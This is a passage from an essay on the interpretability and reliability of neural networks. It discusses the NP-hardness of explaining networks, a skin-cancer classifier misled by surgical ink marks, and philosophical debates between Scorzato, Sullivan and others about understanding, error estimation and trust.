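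To find the smallest change that would help a refused applicant, we first need to know whether any change would help, which means checking whether all the rules can be true together. Even with only three conditions per rule, this is 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, including many in scheduling and route planning, but nobody has found one in more than fifty years. A fast method for answering the applicant's question about every possible network would give fast methods for all of these problems.

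*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, the 2020 paper that ranked linear models and trees above neural networks, proves that the smallest-change question is easy for linear models and decision trees but NP-complete for neural networks. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues (2024) and Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that other kinds of explanation are typically NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) or worse. These include faithfully explaining single decisions or whole models, and finding a small circuit inside a network that does a given job.

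Trying every possibility is impractical even for the small network. A hundred facts can combine in about 10^30 ways, and a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need 40 trillion years. Expertise and equipment make little difference to such a search, because a computer twice as fast could include only one more fact in the same time.

The difficulty has nothing to do with the length of the model's assumptions. A network with 430 such rules about 100 facts can be written in 3,870 characters, which is within Scorzato's range for traditional scientific models. Each rule takes 9 characters, because each of its three conditions needs two digits for the fact and one sign for true or false. Anyone can read the list in a quarter of an hour and understand every line. A reader who has done so knows all the causes of the program's decisions, but may still not know whether it would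 ever accept anybody.

Scorzato acknowledges this kind of limit in a footnote. He writes that knowing a model's assumptions is necessary but not sufficient for saying how its output would change if the input changed, because a complete answer might take unlimited computing power. He adds that this is as true of most modern scientific models as it is of neural networks. On his view, then, computational difficulty can't explain why networks are black boxes and theories are not. It is a separate limit on deriving results from the assumptions, however short or long they are.

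The proofs also show only that no method is fast for every network, if most computer scientists are right about NP-complete problems. A particular network may still be easy to explain. Checking every combination of 100 facts would take trillions of years, but modern programs usually solve a puzzle with 100 facts and 430 rules in less than a second, because they can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. These programs can't solve the hardest puzzles in a reasonable time as the number of facts grows, but a network trained on real data may not resemble those puzzles.

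Oh goes too far in saying that faithful and interpretable explanations are computationally intractable for "most non-trivial models". The proofs show that a class of models contains hard cases, not that most models in the class are hard. The network that adds modulo 113 belongs to a class for which the smallest-change question is hard in general. But once we know that the network adds, the answer is obvious, because changing either of the two numbers is enough to change the sum.

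The proofs also concern exact answers. The applicant might be satisfied if the bank told her about a change that would get her the loan, even without a guarantee that it was the smallest. But someone who has to certify that no small change will make a network fail needs an exact answer, because a search that finds no such change doesn't prove that there is none.

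## A skin-lesion classifier and the dispute over complexity

Doctors must decide how far to trust a medical neural network, although nobody can state its assumptions briefly or prove that it will never fail. Networks that recognise skin cancer in photographs are a good test of whether complexity matters for that decision. Scorzato thinks complexity matters, while the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses one of these networks to argue that it matters much less than people suppose.

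### The classifier and the ink

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took a network already trained to sort everyday photographs and trained it further on 129,450 photographs of skin covering 2,032 diseases. The network gives a probability for each of 757 narrow classes of disease. The probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is the sum of the probabilities of its subtypes. The network has more than 20 million weights. At one character each, they would take up more than 2,000 times the 10,000 characters at the top of Scorzato's range for scientific models.

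The researchers compared the network with 21 dermatologists on photographs of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy. For each photograph, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The network was about as good as the dermatologists at telling melanomas from harmless moles.

Later comparisons favoured the networks more clearly. The systematic review *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection* lists one in which a network had an AUC of 0.86 and 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79. In another, a network did better than 136 of 157 dermatologists. Each comparison used only 100 images, and the dermatologists could not examine the patients. Results from clinics are more mixed. In a study at eight German hospitals, Heinlein and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm recognised more melanomas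 than the dermatologists did but raised more false alarms.

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before a surgeon removes it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how such marks affected a different network, which was already on sale. The test used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each in three versions: without ink, with ink, and cropped to remove the surroundings. In the images without ink, the network mistook 17 harmless moles for melanomas, compared with 58 in the images with ink and 3 in the cropped images. It recognised 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 in the other two versions.

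Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on melanomas than on harmless moles in the training images. This is plausible, because surgeons mark the lesions they intend to cut out. If so, a network that learned to associate ink with melanoma would have made fewer errors in training.

The researchers found this fault without having to interpret the network's weights. They changed one thing in the images and compared the network's outputs. They also made heat maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the network's score, and these highlighted the ink. A computer does use the weights to calculate such a map.

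Heat maps can mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. The simple method that Winkler and colleagues used passed this test. Their main result does not depend on the maps, because adding ink alone changed the classifier's answers.

### Understanding a disease through a model

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, rather than a network's complexity or opacity, limits how well people can use the network to understand the world. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence that the network is connected to the phenomenon in the right way.

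She begins with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The result is the same whether a person or a computer moves the coins, whatever the programming language. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Showing that it did arise that way in real cities requires evidence about people, and researchers published the first limited evidence about twenty years after the model.

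Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One of them, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test does little to predict who will develop it. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on the disease itself, so the link between the network and the disease is uncertain.

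The skin cancer network is her example of a good link. Extensive evidence already connects a mole's appearance to melanoma, so the network can help a doctor understand why a certain mole needs a biopsy. Her example at the other extreme is a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this to support a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the style of the photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

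The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help us understand, so Sullivan concludes that the link explains the difference. Her comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity was the same in all three cases. Two philosophers made this point and several others in a reply to her.

They object to her claim that we can ignore how a model calculates. Her example is a climate model that needs the factorial 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can calculate it in more than one way, and a climate scientist need not know which one it uses. Her critics answer that not knowing the method is harmless only because we know what a factorial is and can say what the program should return for any number. We have no such rule for images. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions, or about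 10^236, and nobody can state briefly which of them show a handwritten 7. We therefore can't say that a network correctly computes a function we already know.

They also argue that her claim depends on what she means by understanding. If an accurate prediction, a possible explanation or a useful hint for further research is enough, then opaque networks provide understanding, but hardly anyone would deny that. But to know why the disease actually occurs, we need to know that the network succeeds for the right reasons, which requires understanding the network better than we do now.

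Researchers can still only partly explain why networks do well on new data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of training images and found that networks could memorise them almost perfectly, but learned nothing useful about new images. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the correct labels. A network's ability to fit its training data therefore does not explain why it learns something general when it could memorise instead. Sullivan's critics think that without such an explanation we can't rule out that a network relies on accidental features of its data.

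The ink is an accidental feature of this kind. The medical evidence connecting the look of moles to melanoma was unchanged, but the classifier relied partly on the ink. Sullivan can call this link uncertainty too, since the classifier was not properly connected to the disease. But to discover the problem, researchers had to learn what the classifier responds to, which is a fact about the model. Her critics conclude that we can't separate evidence about the link from understanding the model.

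Sullivan thinks we still need to know roughly how a model works, and that heat maps can show us this. They can show, for example, that a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. The ink example partly supports her, because a simple experiment was enough to reveal the problem without anyone knowing the weights. But a heat map describes the network's response to a single image, so doctors who have looked at a hundred satisfactory maps still don't know what the network will do with the next image.

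### The disease and the model

Sullivan and Scorzato mean different things by "understanding." Sullivan asks whether doctors can use a network to understand melanoma, while Scorzato asks whether anyone can grasp the assumptions behind the network's predictions.

Suppose a network draws attention to an unfamiliar pattern at the edge of some moles, and clinical studies confirm that the pattern is an early sign of cancer. Doctors now understand melanoma a little better, but the network, with its 20 million weights, is as complex as before. Conversely, a doctor can know every coefficient of a short regression without knowing what causes the disease.

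So Scorzato and Sullivan can both be right. His advice to use networks to look for features assumes that people can learn about the world from a complex model. They would disagree if she claimed that doctors can rely on a network's diagnoses without knowing what those diagnoses depend on, but her argument about understanding does not establish that claim.

### Why an error estimate needs rival models

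Scorzato cares about interpretability mainly because he thinks nobody can assess a model's reliability without it. He distinguishes statistical errors, which follow a known distribution, from systematic errors, which include everything else, such as a biased selection of data. The ink causes a systematic error, so averaging the scores from a hundred photographs of the same inked mole would not remove the error.

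To estimate errors of both kinds, one first has to choose a class C of models that might be right, and then calculate how far their predictions differ. In the Bayesian version, which weights each model by its probability, the estimate is

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, M) · p(M | D).

Here x is a new image, y is a diagnosis and D is the data so far. The sum runs over all models M in the class C.

Suppose that model A looks only at the mole, model B also responds to ink, and both fit all the earlier images equally well. A new hospital sends an image of a harmless mole with ink beside it. A gives a 10% probability of melanoma and B gives 80%. If the class contains both models and they are equally probable, the estimate is 45%, and the doctor can see from the wide gap that it is uncertain. If the class contains only B and slight variations of it, the probabilities might all lie between 75% and 85%,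 and the doctor would see a narrow range around a wrong answer. More images from the old hospital would not reveal the error, because A and B agree on them.

Statisticians have proved that, with enough data, the probabilities initially assigned to the models no longer matter. Scorzato objects that the best-known theorems assume a fixed model with far fewer parameters than data points. Versions for larger models exist, but they assume that most parameters are close to zero. None of these theorems shows that the class C was the right one.

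Other methods have the same weakness. Engineers can train several copies of a network and measure how much their answers vary, but if ink is associated with melanoma in the training images, every copy can learn that association. Engineers can also train a second network to recognise images on which the first is likely to fail, but Scorzato points out that they then have to rely on two networks.

He says that scientists usually agree on which rivals to a traditional model they should consider. He proposes that the class consist of the state of the art, meaning every model that no other model beats under his rule of choice. Someone has to review the models' assumptions and compare the models' lengths to decide which ones belong. This gets harder as the models get longer, because a complex model has many variations that are no more complex than it is, and each might belong in the class. The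 range of possible errors therefore grows, and so does the uncertainty about that range. Even people who reject his definition of the state of the art have to examine assumptions somehow to choose the rivals.

Scorzato argues convincingly that we need to choose a class of models, but the ink example shows that choosing well does not always require examining the weights. The relevant rival was a model that responds to ink, and anyone who knows that dermatologists mark moles with ink before surgery could have thought of it without examining the network.

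A short model can also be unreliable. Imagine a regression on three features that a program measures in each image: the mole's width, its asymmetry and its number of colours. The program might count violet ink as another colour, and the coefficients would not reveal the mistake. But a reviewer would have only three measurements to check, whereas the network could be responding to anything in the image. This advantage is enough for Scorzato, who claims only that lower interpretability makes an assessment of reliability less plausible, not impossible.

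He adds that complex models are harder to improve, because any adjustment may cause losses that nobody notices. Cropping the images removed the fault in the test by Winkler and colleagues. But cropping also removes the skin around the mole, and that skin may contain useful information in other cases.

### Test accuracy and cross-validation

Scorzato thinks that a classifier's accuracy on unseen images, though easier to measure, is not enough to assess it, because future images may differ from the test images in ways nobody has foreseen. If the test and training images come from the same clinics, the melanomas in both will tend to have ink, and relying on ink will raise the classifier's test score. Networks with equal test scores can also behave differently on new kinds of images, as the retrained image classifiers showed.

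The score may also be too high. Most research on image classifiers has used a few public collections of data. If engineers adopt a design after reading that it did well on one of these collections, the test images have influenced their network, even if the network was never trained on them. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

The HLRS reviewer is surprised that Scorzato does not discuss cross-validation, arguably the standard way to estimate errors in machine learning. In a common version, engineers divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth. They do this five times, so that each part serves once as the test. If e₁ to e₅ are the five error rates, the estimate is

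(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) / 5.

This uses all the data and depends less on a single lucky split. The reviewer suggests that Scorzato may have thought his criticism of frequentist methods covered this method, but notes that Bayesians use it too.

The complaint is fair, but the HLRS reviewer also explains why cross-validation would not make test accuracy reliable. Cross-validation is valid only if all the examples, including future ones, are drawn independently from the same distribution, and in practice people often can't ensure this. If ink goes with melanoma in the whole collection, it does so in all five parts, and a network will score higher in cross-validation by using it.

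Engineers could instead divide the images by hospital and always test the network on a hospital absent from its training. This might reveal the fault if some hospitals photograph moles before marking them, but not if they all mark first. So even the choice of how to divide the data depends on an assumption about what might differ in future, as Scorzato would expect.

### Reliability without transparency

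In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can trust a computer simulation even if nobody can follow its steps. According to their view, computational reliabilism, someone is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program and its results, checks that the results survive changes in the model, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma extended this view to medical AI, adding that a doctor who is justified in believing an output must still decide whether to act on it.

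The ink case seems to support their view, because Winkler and colleagues found the fault by testing whether ink changed the network's answers, which did not require a transparent model. However, the fault raises an old problem for reliabilism. Every output belongs to many processes, which may not be equally reliable. The network correctly classified 84% of the harmless moles without ink and 46% of those with ink. A doctor who knew only the first figure would have trusted the network too much on inked moles. To avoid this, she would have had to know that ink affected its accuracy.

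The evidence Durán and Formanek call for is also easier to get for simulations. A programmer can check whether a simulation of the planets correctly solves Newton's equations, but there are no such equations to check a skin-cancer network's answers against. The case for its reliability rests much more on its past results, which tell us little about conditions that have not yet occurred.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity often does no harm in science because researchers use networks to find ideas and then justify the ideas by other means. Mathematicians, for example, suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones, and it was right 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. An analysis of its predictions pointed to three geometric quantities,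 which the mathematicians used to form a conjecture. They found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved it. The proof does not mention the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken it.

Duede's other example concerns the locations of aftershocks. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583 and a network reached 0.85, so geophysicists learned that they could improve the theory. They looked for known physical quantities that matched the network's forecasts and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Here too, the improved theory needs its own evidence.

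Scorzato agrees that a network's reliability matters little if someone checks its results independently, and he gives protein structure prediction as an example. Duede mentions protein folding as a case where opacity hinders justification. The two views are compatible because people use these predictions differently. A biologist has to trust the network when accepting a predicted structure as the result, but not when treating it as a candidate to confirm in the laboratory.

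Skin-cancer networks also have both uses. If a doctor biopsies every mole that the network flags, a pathologist examines the tissue and catches the false alarms. The ink fault would then have led to unnecessary biopsies of 58 of the 107 harmless moles, instead of 17. The extra biopsies would have been a real burden on the patients, but nobody would have received a false diagnosis of cancer.

However, nobody checks the moles that the network clears. A network that has learned to associate ink with melanoma might give too low a score to a melanoma without ink. The one melanoma that the classifier missed had no ink in the image, and the classifier detected it when ink was present, though a single case proves little. Scorzato says that reliability becomes very important when people need to know how many cases a method misses. To find out how many melanomas this network misses, doctors would have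 to biopsy some of the moles it cleared or follow those patients for years.
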